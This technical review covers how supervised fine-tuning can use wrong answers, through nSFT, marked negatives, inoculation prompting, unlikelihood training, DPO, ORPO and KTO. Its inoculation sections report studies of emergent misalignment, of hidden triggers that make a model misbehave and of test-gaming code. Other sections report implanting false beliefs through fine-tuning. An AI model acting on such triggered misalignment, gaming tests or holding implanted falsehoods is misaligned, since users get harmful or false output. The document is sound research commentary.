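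The proof treats the two kinds of test mistake separately. When the classifier accepts an error, the model has given that error a probability above the threshold, so the model writes the error at least that often. When the classifier rejects a valid answer, the model has given that answer too little probability. If the model is calibrated, the missing probability stays among the answers below the threshold, and nearly all of it must go to errors when plausible errors far outnumber valid answers.

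Suppose users ask a model for the birthdays of 1,000 people, each equally often. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and "I don't know" is also a valid answer. The training distribution always gives the correct date. The model has learned 800 of the dates and knows nothing about the other 200. The table compares a version that guesses a random date for those 200 with one that says "I don't know".

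| | Guesses | Says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dates that the classifier rejects | 20% | 20% |
| Error rate on the test | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $\delta$ | 0 | 0.20 |
| Lower bound on wrong answers | 0.195 | Below 0 |
| Actual rate of wrong answers | 0.199 | 0 |

The guessing model almost exactly meets the bound. The other model avoids every error by answering "I don't know", which never appears in the training distribution. Cross-entropy loss favours guessing. On the 200 unknown dates, it is 5.9 nats per answer for the guessing model and infinite for a model that never gives a date. More generally, $\delta$ equals the size of the change in the loss when the model scales the probabilities of all accepted answers up or down together. If $\delta$ is not zero, scaling them in one direction would lower the loss, so training should make $\delta$ small in a sufficiently flexible model.

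The inequality assumes error-free training data, but it does not show that a lack of negative examples causes the errors. The classification test already includes labelled errors, and even so, birthdays are hard to classify because they follow no pattern. Learning that 7 March is wrong for one person raises the chance of guessing that person's birthday only from 1 in 365 to 1 in 364 and doesn't help with anyone else's, whereas one correct answer gives the date itself. Negative examples could not teach a model the missing dates, but they could still teach it to stop guessing.

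Errors can also come from a model that is too weak for the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model chooses between "her mind" and "his mind" in the same way for both. If the two prompts are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however many labels it trains on.

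Kalai and colleagues also estimate the error rate for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The underlying theorem subtracts several terms from the 20%, including $(35 + 6 \ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for 100 million.

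If an SFT dataset contains 60,000 birthdays, each appearing once, a calibrated model that knows nothing except those examples will get at least about 58% of questions from the same distribution wrong. This bound does not carry over directly to a pretrained model, which may already know many of the dates.

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, since a system could look up a fixed set of answers and otherwise say "I don't know". In SFT, the developer chooses the target answers. If the targets for the 200 unknown birthdays were "I don't know", the model that declines to guess would match its training distribution perfectly and make no errors. Correct examples would then be enough on those prompts, if the developer knew which dates the model lacked.

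### When absence counts as evidence

In Gold's model, a correct example can arrive after any delay, so a learner can conclude nothing from not having seen it yet. If examples arrive with stable frequencies, a sentence's long absence is evidence that it is not correct. In a classic 1969 result on probabilistic grammars, which specify how often each sentence occurs, James Horning showed that a learner can settle on the right grammar from correct examples alone.

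A comparison by de Marcken shows how correct examples alone can favour a narrow grammar over a broad one. The narrow grammar produces only strings with an "a" at each end and one or more "b"s between them, while the broad grammar produces any string of "a"s and "b"s. Both allow "aba", but the narrow grammar gives it a probability of 1/2 and the broad one only 1/128, because the broad grammar spreads its probability over many strings that never appear. A second example, "abba", has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow grammar and 5/2,048 under the broad one. Together, the two examples favour the narrow grammar by a factor of about 6,550. Even a learner that initially considered the broad grammar a thousand times more likely would now prefer the narrow one.

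This is indirect negative evidence, and cross-entropy already uses it, since lowering the loss means raising the probability of the examples. As calculated earlier, moving 1% of a model's probability to bad answers raises the loss by only about 0.01 nats per target answer. Over 1,000 target answers, the increase adds up to about 10 nats, which makes the whole set about 23,000 times less likely. Correct answers can therefore provide strong evidence against a general habit that would affect many prompts, but they provide little evidence about a mistake that affects only one prompt, because the comparison may then depend on a single answer.

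To use indirect negative evidence, a learner needs some expectation of how often a correct string would appear. Random sampling alone is not enough. Suppose numbers below −3 would make up 10% of the examples if they were correct. The chance of seeing none in 100 examples would then be about 0.003%, so their absence is strong evidence that they are incorrect. If they might make up only one example in a million, their absence is almost no evidence. Kalavasis and colleagues also draw their examples at random, but their impossibility result still holds because the learner must succeed for every possible set of frequencies.

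A learner also cannot tell from a string's absence whether it is wrong or just rare. De Marcken notes that a child learning English will often hear "eat your peas" and "clean your plate" but not "clean your peas". The last phrase is grammatical, but people rarely have a reason to say it. A learner that treats absence as evidence of an error will reject some correct sentences, just as SFT lowers the probability of good answers that are not in the dataset.

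### How much carries over to fine-tuning

Strictly speaking, Gold's impossibility result does not apply to a neural network. With a fixed number of parameters stored at fixed precision, a network can represent only finitely many different models. Every finite family of languages is identifiable, because a learner needs only one string to rule out each smaller language contained in the correct one. The practical question is how many examples this takes. *Language Generation* (2025) proves that for finite families of context-free languages, a standard class in the theory of grammar, no computable formula bounds the number of examples needed even to generate correct strings.

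Pretraining makes a larger difference. Gold's strings carry no information about other strings, but a sentence like "The capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney" is a correct example that also identifies a wrong answer. Pretraining text contains many such corrections, so a pretrained model begins fine-tuning with information about which answers are false, even if no dataset labelled them.

Karbasi and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a language model's internal states, using sentences labelled as true or false. The classifier performed much better than methods based on the model's output probabilities, which suggests that pretraining had already taught the model something about the difference between true and false sentences. The classifier still needed labels, but only to learn how to detect this existing distinction, which is far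 easier than learning from scratch which statements are false.

The theoretical limit matters most for rules that a model cannot learn in pretraining. Suppose a shop gives refunds only within 30 days of purchase and fine-tunes a model on conversations in which staff approved refunds after 5, 12 and 20 days. A model that approves every request fits these examples as well as one that follows the rule, just as $L_\infty$ fits every example from $L_3$.

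Indirect negative evidence doesn't help here either. The dataset contains no late requests, but SFT normally computes no loss on prompts, so their absence does not affect the loss. The model's general knowledge of shops might lead it to expect some time limit, but not this one. An approval on day 31, labelled as wrong, would rule out unconditional refunds. So would an ordinary target answer that refuses a request on day 31, as long as the developer thought to include that prompt.

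## Using negative answers while keeping the same loss

A negative answer can show a developer what kind of prompt is missing from the dataset. If a fine-tuned model approves a refund on day 31 when the shop's limit is 30 days, the developer knows to add examples of late requests. But cross-entropy raises the probability of whatever text is in the target answer, so a developer who keeps this loss can't use the mistaken approval as the target for that request.

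| Method | Prompt | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding | The late request | Another sampled answer that refuses, if there is one |
| Rewriting | The late request | A corrected version that refuses |
| Critique | The late request and the approval | "This is wrong because the limit is 30 days" |
| Marking | The late request, marked "incorrect" | The approval |
| Inoculation prompting | "You approve every refund", then the late request | The approval |
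| Raw training | The late request | The approval |

Discarding, rewriting and critique train the model on correct text. Marking, inoculation prompting and raw training make the approval itself more likely, at least after the prompt used in training.

### Discarding and rewriting wrong answers

In rejection sampling, a developer samples several answers to each prompt and trains only on the correct ones. *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard way to prepare worked solutions, where a stronger model writes them and a filter keeps those with the right final answer.

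Discarding the wrong answers still has an effect, because it changes which text the model imitates. Suppose a model samples its own answers and 40% of them are right. If it then fitted only the correct ones perfectly, it would be right every time on those prompts, without training on a wrong answer.

When every attempt at a problem fails, the filter keeps nothing from it. With eight attempts per problem, a problem that the model solves 5% of the time has a 66% chance of being left out of the dataset. On average it supplies 0.4 correct solutions, while a problem with a 90% success rate supplies 7.2. The dataset therefore over-represents problems the model can already solve. A filter that checks only the final answer also keeps solutions that reach it through faulty reasoning.

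Rewriting wrong answers keeps hard problems in the training data. Tian and colleagues describe a common strategy in which a teacher model turns a failed solution into a correct one, which then becomes the target. This requires a teacher that can solve the problem. It is also hard to measure how much the failed attempt helps, because the model might have learned as much from the teacher's solutions to randomly chosen problems.

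A target answer that contains both the mistake and its correction would also train the model to write the mistake. Moving the failed attempt into the prompt avoids this, because training software normally computes no loss on the prompt. The model then learns how to continue after a failed attempt without being directly trained to write it.

### Training on critiques

Critique training also puts the wrong answer in the prompt, and the target is a critique of it. The prompt might contain the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger and the answer "9.11 is bigger", and the target might explain that nine tenths is more than eleven hundredths. Training raises the probability of this explanation given the question and the wrong answer. It doesn't directly lower the probability of the wrong answer given the question alone, so any decrease has to come through the parameters that both predictions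 share.

A model can recognise an error and still make it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law, without training it on critiques. The model used this false law to solve physics problems, yet it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Critique data also need correct attempts. If every attempt is wrong, a model can fit the opening of every target critique by objecting to whatever it reads.

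### Questions built from a model's own mistakes

In *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) turn a model's mistakes into new questions with correct answers, a method they call negative-supervised fine-tuning (nSFT). Most of their experiments start from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images and has already been through SFT. They took 10,000 items from each of three datasets and had the model write its own answers to compare with the reference answers.

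For OCRVQA, a set of questions about book covers, they compared the two answers without a language model and built two questions from each mistake. When the model labelled a travel book as a recipe book, the new questions were "Is this a travel book?", answered "Yes", and "Is this a recipe book?", answered "No". For two sets of image descriptions, GPT-4 used a list of error types, such as wrong colours, counts and locations, to find errors and wrote a conversation that corrected them.

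The loss is ordinary cross-entropy on both kinds of target:

$$L_{\text{nSFT}} = L_{\text{SFT}}(y_c) + L_{\text{SFT}}(G(y_r))$$

Here $y_c$ is the reference answer, $y_r$ is the model's own answer, and $G(y_r)$ is the conversation built from its mistakes. Training never uses the flawed answer $y_r$ as a target. The word "No" after a question about a recipe book labels it as wrong in the data.

Zhu and colleagues compared nSFT with continued SFT on the reference answers and with three DPO-based preference optimisation methods. One of these methods treated the reference answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. The table shows the total improvement over the starting model on three hallucination benchmarks.

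| Training | OCRVQA | TextCaps (short captions) | LLaVA-150k (long captions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued SFT | −1.6 | +2.4 | +5.1 |
| DPO with reference answers | +0.6 | +3.9 | +1.3 |
| SeVa (DPO) | +8.7 | +7.8 | +5.8 |
| SIMA (DPO) | +5.1 | +5.6 | +9.6 |
| nSFT | +8.9 | +9.9 | +11.8 |

More than half of the 9.9 points on TextCaps came from CHAIR, a benchmark that measures how often a description mentions objects that are not in the image. But on tests of general image comprehension, SeVa gained more than nSFT after training on TextCaps (4.8 points compared with 4.2).

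GPT-4 is a serious confound in the two caption experiments. It writes new, correct material about each image, so nSFT trains on more information than continued SFT. The book-cover experiment is a partial check, because no stronger model wrote its questions, and nSFT still gained 8.9 points while continued SFT lost 1.6. But nSFT had extra questions in that experiment too. A better control would add the same number of questions about details the model had already got right.

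The closest test removed the list of error types from GPT-4's instructions. The gain on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't there, fell from 0.6 points to 0.1, and the gain on MMBench, a general benchmark, fell from 0.7 to 0.1. So extra text from GPT-4 was not enough by itself, although the list may have produced better questions for reasons unrelated to the model's mistakes. Removing the reference answers from training made almost no difference.

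Some of the deficit of continued SFT may come from the model drifting from its starting point, since continued SFT, unlike DPO, does not limit this drift. When Zhu and colleagues added such a limit to continued SFT, its score on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, rose from 56.6 to 57.8. nSFT scored 58.1 without the limit. The limit therefore closed 1.2 points of the 1.5-point gap with nSFT without any negative answers, and about half the gap on two other benchmarks.

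Zhu and colleagues conclude that preference training still handles the worst cases better than nSFT. They had GPT-4 grade the accuracy of answers from 0 to 10, then averaged each model's ten lowest grades. On TextCaps, this average was 0.40 before training, 0.70 after nSFT, 1.13 after DPO with reference answers and 1.72 after SeVa. The pattern is less clear on the other datasets. nSFT and SeVa scored almost the same on long captions, and nSFT beat DPO with reference answers on book covers. Averages over ten answers are also noisy.

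The nSFT paper suggests that DPO lowers the logits of bad answers while nSFT raises those of good ones. In its example, a computer's desktop is red, but the original model prefers the answer "White".

| Model | Logit of "Red" | Logit of "White" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.29 | 20.65 | −0.36 |
| After DPO | 20.32 | 19.72 | +0.60 |
| After nSFT | 21.33 | 20.61 | +0.72 |

Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so DPO and nSFT produce nearly the same probabilities in this example. Among the four colours listed, "Red" rises from 37% of the probability to 59% after DPO and 63% after nSFT. The example cannot explain why the methods would differ in their worst cases.

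### Marking answers as good or bad

A developer can train on good and bad answers together by stating in the prompt which kind follows. Renxi Wang and colleagues proposed negative-aware training in 2024 for models that act as agents. In this method, a prefix marks each training example as a success or a failure, and the developer asks for the successful kind when the model is in use. Chain of hindsight, a 2023 method by Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, places answers of different quality in one training text and describes each in words such as "good" and "bad".

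The marks do contain the information that raw targets lack. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(y \mid x, \text{good}) = \frac{P(y \mid x)\, P(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{good} \mid x)}$$

so a model that has learned which answers earn the mark "good" can use this to favour them. But the loss doesn't require the model to make that comparison. It treats the same question with two different marks as two different prompts. With unlimited data, the best model would answer the prompt marked "good" exactly as if the developer had discarded all the bad answers.

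With finite data, negative answers can help or hurt, depending on what carries over between the marks. Suppose the model gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 each under both marks. A step of size 1 on "Canberra" under "good" changes the two logits by +0.5 and −0.5, which raises "Canberra" to 0.73. If half the effect of an equal step on "Sydney" under "bad" carries over to "good", it cancels half of that logit change, and "Canberra" reaches only 0.62 under "good".

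Marked negatives are more useful when they share valid steps with good answers, because the model can carry those steps over to the good answers it generates. They could also help if the model learned to reverse its preference when the mark changes. If the model ignored the marks, it would learn the mixture of good and bad answers, so with equal numbers of each in the dataset, half of its answers would be bad.

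### When the model learns the text despite the label

Slocum and colleagues tested how well fine-tuning can teach a model false claims. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as articles saying that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, a large model from Meta, with a loss like the one used in pretraining. Across 24 claims of varying plausibility, the trained models generally repeated the claims and used them in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven.

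The models still adopted the claims when the documents were labelled as false, except for egregious claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the inverse cube law. They did not adopt the claims when told to pretend that the documents were true.

A warning after training had little effect either. One model had learned the false claim that Kansas voters narrowly approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022, when they rejected it. The model still said the amendment had passed by 52% to 48% after being told that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. A model that had only read the claim in its prompt gave the true result.

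"This is false" and "pretend this is true" may have different effects because one helps the model predict the text more than the other. A warning that a document is false does not indicate which false claim it contains, so the claim remains hard to predict and the gradient remains large. An instruction to play along may make the claim easier to predict.

Putting a statement in front of the training text can also teach a model to accept such statements. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to train a model to treat any false fact in its prompt like something it had learned in pretraining. Each training document followed a tag that stated the document's false fact. On some tests, this single round of training worked almost as well as fine-tuning on each fact separately, as Slocum and colleagues did, but on others it did worse. The rate at which the models accepted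 false facts kept rising with the number of facts in training.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tested training on false answers that the data explicitly requested. It selected 12 facts on which the base model strongly preferred the true outcome and built three datasets for each. One gave the true outcome, another told the model to answer according to the false outcome without admitting that it was false, and a third described a coherent world in which the false outcome had happened. Training on the requested false answers still induced misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour beyond the facts themselves. The degree of misalignment was different with the alternative-world dataset, so the framing matters.

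### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the start of each training example and leaves it out when the model is used. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it on mathematics answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 used Spanish and capitals on unrelated prompts. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English but still often used capitals. Inoculating against capitals instead produced Spanish answers with almost no capitals.

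In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish half included the instruction, the model reliably answered in French.

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. This fits the gradient of cross-entropy. Suppose the first Spanish word of an answer has a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary prompt. A step of size 1 raises its logit by 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the same step raises the logit by only 0.05. The capital letters still have a low probability, so the model still learns them.

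The meaning of the instruction is essential. One test used emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as code with security flaws, also gives harmful answers on unrelated topics. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this effect, and so did a description of code with subtle errors. A meaningless trigger string did not, nor did a placebo instruction that closely resembled the description but didn't mention errors. Marking bad data with an arbitrary token may therefore fail, because the token initially has no meaning to the model.

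The developer does not always need to know which examples are bad. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 samples of insecure code, each with a hidden trigger in its prompt, with 6,000 secure samples. Without inoculation, the trigger made the model give misaligned answers. An instruction saying that the assistant was evil only when the prompt contained "an unusual token" largely prevented this, even though it did not name the trigger or identify the affected examples.

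In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to code that passes only the tests it was given. They instruct the model to write code that works on the provided test case and fails on all other inputs. They expect instructions that elicit the behaviour more strongly to inoculate better, so they suggest trying several on the model before fine-tuning and choosing the one that elicits it most.

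That advice is hard to follow when a model refuses harmful requests. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that, before training, its instructions often failed to elicit bad advice or broader misalignment. It tested ten rephrasings, and the best one asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

Inoculated models can also still produce the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues brought out broad misalignment in them with system prompts such as "You write insecure code". *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a prompt is more likely to bring the behaviour back if it puts the model in an internal state close to the one it had during inoculated training. Similarity between internal states predicted this better than similarity in wording, though the evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

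Inoculation makes it safer to train on data that mix useful and harmful traits, but it does not teach a model to avoid the harmful ones. Models trained on insecure code with the "evil assistant" instruction still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed. Tan and colleagues suggest this happened because the instruction targeted the broader misalignment. The method can help a developer who wants the useful part of a bad answer, but teaching the model to stop making a particular mistake requires a target answer that does not contain it.

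### Training on wrong reasoning without a label

Training on raw negative answers seems the least promising option. If the target is "It is Sydney", training makes that wrong answer more likely. A long chain of reasoning is different, because most of its steps can be correct even when the conclusion is wrong.

In an example from Tian and colleagues, a model misreads a graph of the distance a car has travelled, taking each gridline as 40 miles instead of 20. It then calculates 320 miles in five hours, or 64 miles per hour, when the correct speed is 32. The rest of its method is sound. Cross-entropy gives every token the same weight, so training on this text mostly teaches the model to count hours, add distances and check its work.

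To test whether such text helps, the researchers had Qwen3-8B write solutions to mathematics problems and sorted them by whether the final answer was correct. They then fine-tuned five models on correct solutions, incorrect ones or a balanced mixture. The comparison was reasonably well controlled: the correct and incorrect sets came from the same teacher, were the same size and used the same training settings, and no solution exceeded 8,192 tokens. The results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model were as follows.

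| Training solutions | Mathematics | General reasoning | Planning and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.95 | 44.49 | 43.03 |
| Correct | 53.51 | 51.44 | 50.99 |
| Incorrect | 53.48 | 66.19 | 55.40 |
| Both | 52.66 | 65.60 | 55.17 |

Across the five models, the incorrect solutions led to scores 11.97 points higher on general reasoning and 4.11 points higher on planning and medicine. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the variety of errors, which they say slows overfitting and encourages exploration. Models trained on incorrect solutions also spread their probability more widely while reasoning and used more words such as "wait" and "maybe".

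Many of the solutions marked incorrect may have been correct. When Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the errors, it put 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics solutions, or 71%, in a category for faulty evaluation, where the reference answer is wrong or software misreads a correct answer. Gemini's classifications may also contain mistakes, but they make it doubtful that the main experiment measured the effect of wrong reasoning.

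A second experiment used solutions to MMLU questions, where the same category accounted for only 23% of the negatives. The advantage outside the training domain was much smaller in this experiment, averaging 1.98 points on mathematics and 1.35 on planning and medicine. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The paper also does not describe matching the problems in the two sets. Problems that the teacher fails are probably harder, and harder problems may lead to longer solutions with more checking. A stronger test would take one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, verify both, and match their lengths.

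These results are consistent with the idea that SFT imitates whatever it is given, because a model that copies a solution with 2,000 sound tokens and 20 faulty ones learns mostly sound reasoning. Tian and colleagues' training method, GLOW, also treats the negatives as additional data. It does not use the labels and gives more weight to examples whose loss fell little since the previous pass. For the model in the table, GLOW raised the mathematics score from 52.66 with the plain mixture to 55.18, and the general reasoning score from 65.60 to 67.25.

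In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) found less benefit from SFT on incorrect solutions when they applied it later in training, to three models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Each model's average over seven benchmarks fell, from 39.43 to 37.86, from 32.14 to 31.89 and from 24.53 to 23.42. Some scores outside mathematics improved. The Llama model, for example, rose from 69.80 to 74.49 on ARC, a set of school science questions, but fell from 22.65 to 14.82 on one set of competition problems. Di and colleagues report no run with SFT on correct solutions at that stage, so further SFT of any kind might have caused the decline.

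## Adding a term that lowers the probability of negative answers

Cross-entropy with its sign reversed makes an answer less likely. The obvious way to train on a negative answer $y^-$ is therefore to add such a term to the SFT loss on the target answer $y^+$:

$$L = -\log P(y^+ \mid x) + \log P(y^- \mid x)$$

Ren notes that negative updates like this are common in machine unlearning, which removes private or harmful material from a model, and in preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Most of these methods modify the reversed term because it ruins the model if left unchanged.

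### Why the reversed loss collapses

The SFT loss cannot fall below zero, but the reversed term has no lower limit. When the probability of the negative answer falls from 1% to 0.01% and then to 0.0001%, its logarithm falls from −4.6 to −9.2 and then to −13.8. Training can therefore always lower the loss further by making an already negligible answer even less likely.

At a single position with negative token $n$, a step of size $\eta$ lowers the logit of $n$ by $\eta(1 - p_n)$ and raises the logit of every other token $w$ by $\eta p_w$. The push on $n$ gets stronger as $n$ becomes less likely, whereas in SFT the push on the target fades as the target becomes more likely. The factor $1 - p_n$ is 0.40 when $n$ has a probability of 0.60 and 0.99 when it has a probability of 0.01, and it stays close to 1 as the probability falls further.

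Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *RIFT* that the derivative of the reversed loss with respect to the answer's probability becomes infinite as that probability approaches zero, which they call gradient explosion. The gradient with respect to the logits stays finite, because changing a logit barely changes a tiny probability and the two effects cancel. The damage occurs because this gradient stays near its maximum size however small the probability becomes, so training keeps changing the logits. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) report that this drives logits towards minus infinity and eventually causes degenerate behaviour. They add that the problem does not appear when the model generates new answers for each update, since it hardly ever generates an answer that has become rare. A fixed dataset includes that answer on every pass, so its probability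 keeps being pushed down.

A term that lowers the probability of a wrong answer also doesn't specify which answer should replace it. If a shop's model approves a refund on day 31 when the limit is 30 days, lowering the probability of "approved" doesn't ensure that "declined" becomes the most likely answer.

### The squeezing effect

The probability taken from a negative answer goes mostly to whatever the model already rated most likely. Suppose the model gives 0.70 to its most likely token, 0.29 to a good alternative and 0.01 to the negative token. One gradient step of size 1 changes their logits by +0.70, +0.29 and −0.99. Repeating the step gives the later rows of the table.

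| | Favourite | Good answer | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 |
| After one step | 0.783 | 0.215 | 0.002 |
| After two steps | 0.865 | 0.135 | 0.0004 |
| After three steps | 0.930 | 0.070 | 0.00006 |

The negative answer's probability could fall by at most 0.01, but the good answer's fell by 0.22. The good answer's logit rose at every step, but the most likely answer's logit rose more, so the good answer's share of the probability shrank. If the most likely answer is also wrong, training against a rare error has made a common error more likely.

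Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple softmax model that the negative always loses probability and the most likely other answer always gains. They also describe trends without a guarantee: other unlikely answers tend to lose, and they lose more when the model is already concentrated on a few answers or when the negative is already rare. A small-step approximation explains these trends. For any token $w$ other than the negative,

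$$\Delta \log p_w \approx \eta \left( p_w + p_n - \sum_v p_v^2 \right)$$

The sum of squares is close to 1 when one token has nearly all the probability and close to 0 when many tokens share it. In the example it is 0.57, so the good answer, at 0.29, loses probability. If the negative had started at 0.70, with 0.20 for the best alternative and 0.10 for another, the bracket would be positive for both alternatives. One step would raise them to 0.28 and 0.13 and lower the negative to 0.59. Reducing the probability of a likely mistake therefore makes the alternatives more likely, while reducing that of an unlikely mistake mostly raises the probability of the token that was already most likely.

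Ren and Sutherland looked for the squeezing effect in DPO, the preference method described below. Almost every kind of answer they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones. To see where the probability went, they fed the model each preferred answer and added up the log-probabilities of the most likely token at each position. This total rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. The rise shows that the model's predictions became more concentrated, which is what squeezing would produce. It doesn't show that any particular answer became more likely, because the most likely tokens need not form a sentence.

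Their remedy is to run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers are no longer rare when DPO starts to lower their probability. Before DPO, this made the model slightly worse. It won 47% of comparisons against a model with ordinary SFT, with ChatGPT as judge. After four passes of DPO on both models, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude.

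### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, replace the reversed term with one that has a lower limit. For a negative token $n$, the unlikelihood loss is

$$\ell_{\text{UL}} = -\log(1 - p_n)$$

The unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1 - p_n)$, reaches zero when $p_n$, the probability of the negative token $n$, does. A step of size $\eta$ lowers the logit of $n$ by $\eta p_n$, so the change shrinks as the token becomes less likely. The other logits rise by the same total amount, divided in proportion to their tokens' probabilities. In the squeezing example, one step would leave the good answer's probability at 0.289 and the negative answer's at 0.0098, so it would have almost no effect, good or bad.

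The method is more useful against likely mistakes. In the earlier example about 9.11 and 9.9, the right token started at 0.30 and the wrong one at 0.60. Adding the unlikelihood loss on "11" to the SFT loss on "9", with equal weight, gives these results after one step of size 1:

| | Change in logit, SFT | Change in logit, both losses | Probability after SFT | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
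| "9" (right) | +0.70 | +1.15 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| "11" (wrong) | −0.60 | −1.20 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Other token | −0.10 | +0.05 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The third token's logit now rises. Welleck and colleagues point out that, if the two losses have equal weight, this happens to every unlabelled token once the negative token's probability exceeds one half. Labelling one mistake can therefore raise the logits of the other alternatives, which SFT alone would lower.

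Welleck and colleagues used this kind of term to stop repetition rather than false answers. When a standard model chose the most likely token each time, 43% of its short word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The researchers used tokens from the preceding text as negatives, and in a second version they penalised repeated sequences in the model's own output. Software can find repetitions token by token, but a wrong answer usually comes with one label for the whole text. Penalising every token of "It is Sydney" would also lower the probability of "It" and "is", which are part of the correct answer too.

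### ORPO and DPO

Comparing the negative answer with a better one deals with part of this problem. ORPO, the method that Hong and colleagues proposed after their pilot experiment, adds such a comparison to SFT:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}}(y^+) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left( \log \frac{\text{odds}(y^+)}{\text{odds}(y^-)} \right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{\bar{P}(y)}{1 - \bar{P}(y)}$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The added term cannot fall below zero. Before the factor $\lambda$, it lowers $\log \bar{P}(y^-)$ with strength

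$$\frac{1}{1 + \text{odds}(y^+)/\text{odds}(y^-)} \cdot \frac{1}{1 - \bar{P}(y^-)}$$

For "It is Canberra" and "It is Sydney", with geometric means of 0.49 and 0.62, the strength is 1.66. If training moved the means to 0.90 and 0.30, the strength would fall to 0.065. Meanwhile, the SFT term keeps raising the target's probability.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, has no SFT term. It measures both answers against a frozen reference model, usually the result of SFT:

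$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{P(y^+ \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P(y^- \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right)$$

Each training step raises $\log P(y^+)$ and lowers $\log P(y^-)$ with the same strength, $\beta(1 - a)$, where $a$ is the value of $\sigma$ in the formula. At the start of training, $a = 0.5$ because the model and the reference are identical. The strength decreases as $\log P(y^+)$ rises relative to $\log P(y^-)$.

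DPO's weight can fade very slowly. At the common setting $\beta = 0.1$, it drops to a fifth of its starting value only when the ratio of the two probabilities has grown by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. In a long answer, this change of 22 nats is spread over many tokens, but training still has plenty of time to push down an answer that was never likely before the weight fades. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, likewise finds that DPO's weight is often too weak to prevent squeezing when the negative is easy to reject.

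Squeezing is weaker when the two answers share wording. In "It is Canberra" and "It is Sydney", the upward and downward pushes on "It is" cancel exactly. At the last position, if logits could move freely, DPO would raise "Canberra" and lower "Sydney" by the same amount and leave all other logits unchanged, so nothing would be squeezed. Once two answers diverge, however, each continues in its own context, so the later tokens of the negative receive the reversed cross-entropy push, scaled by $\beta(1-a)$.

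### Single labels and self-generated negatives

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, or KTO, needs only a label on each answer, so a shop could use the refund approval on day 31 without writing a better reply. *KTO* (2024) takes its form from prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses against a reference point. With $r = \log(P/P_{\text{ref}})$ for the labelled answer, the loss is

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D \left[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\right] & \text{for a desirable answer} \\ \lambda_U \left[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\right] & \text{for an undesirable one} \end{cases}$$

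The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let a developer compensate for having more labels of one kind than the other. *MR-Align* (2025), which applies KTO to factual accuracy, describes KTO as robust to such an imbalance. The reference point $z_0$ is the model's average KL divergence from the reference model over the prompts in the dataset, as *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) explains in adapting the method to image generators.

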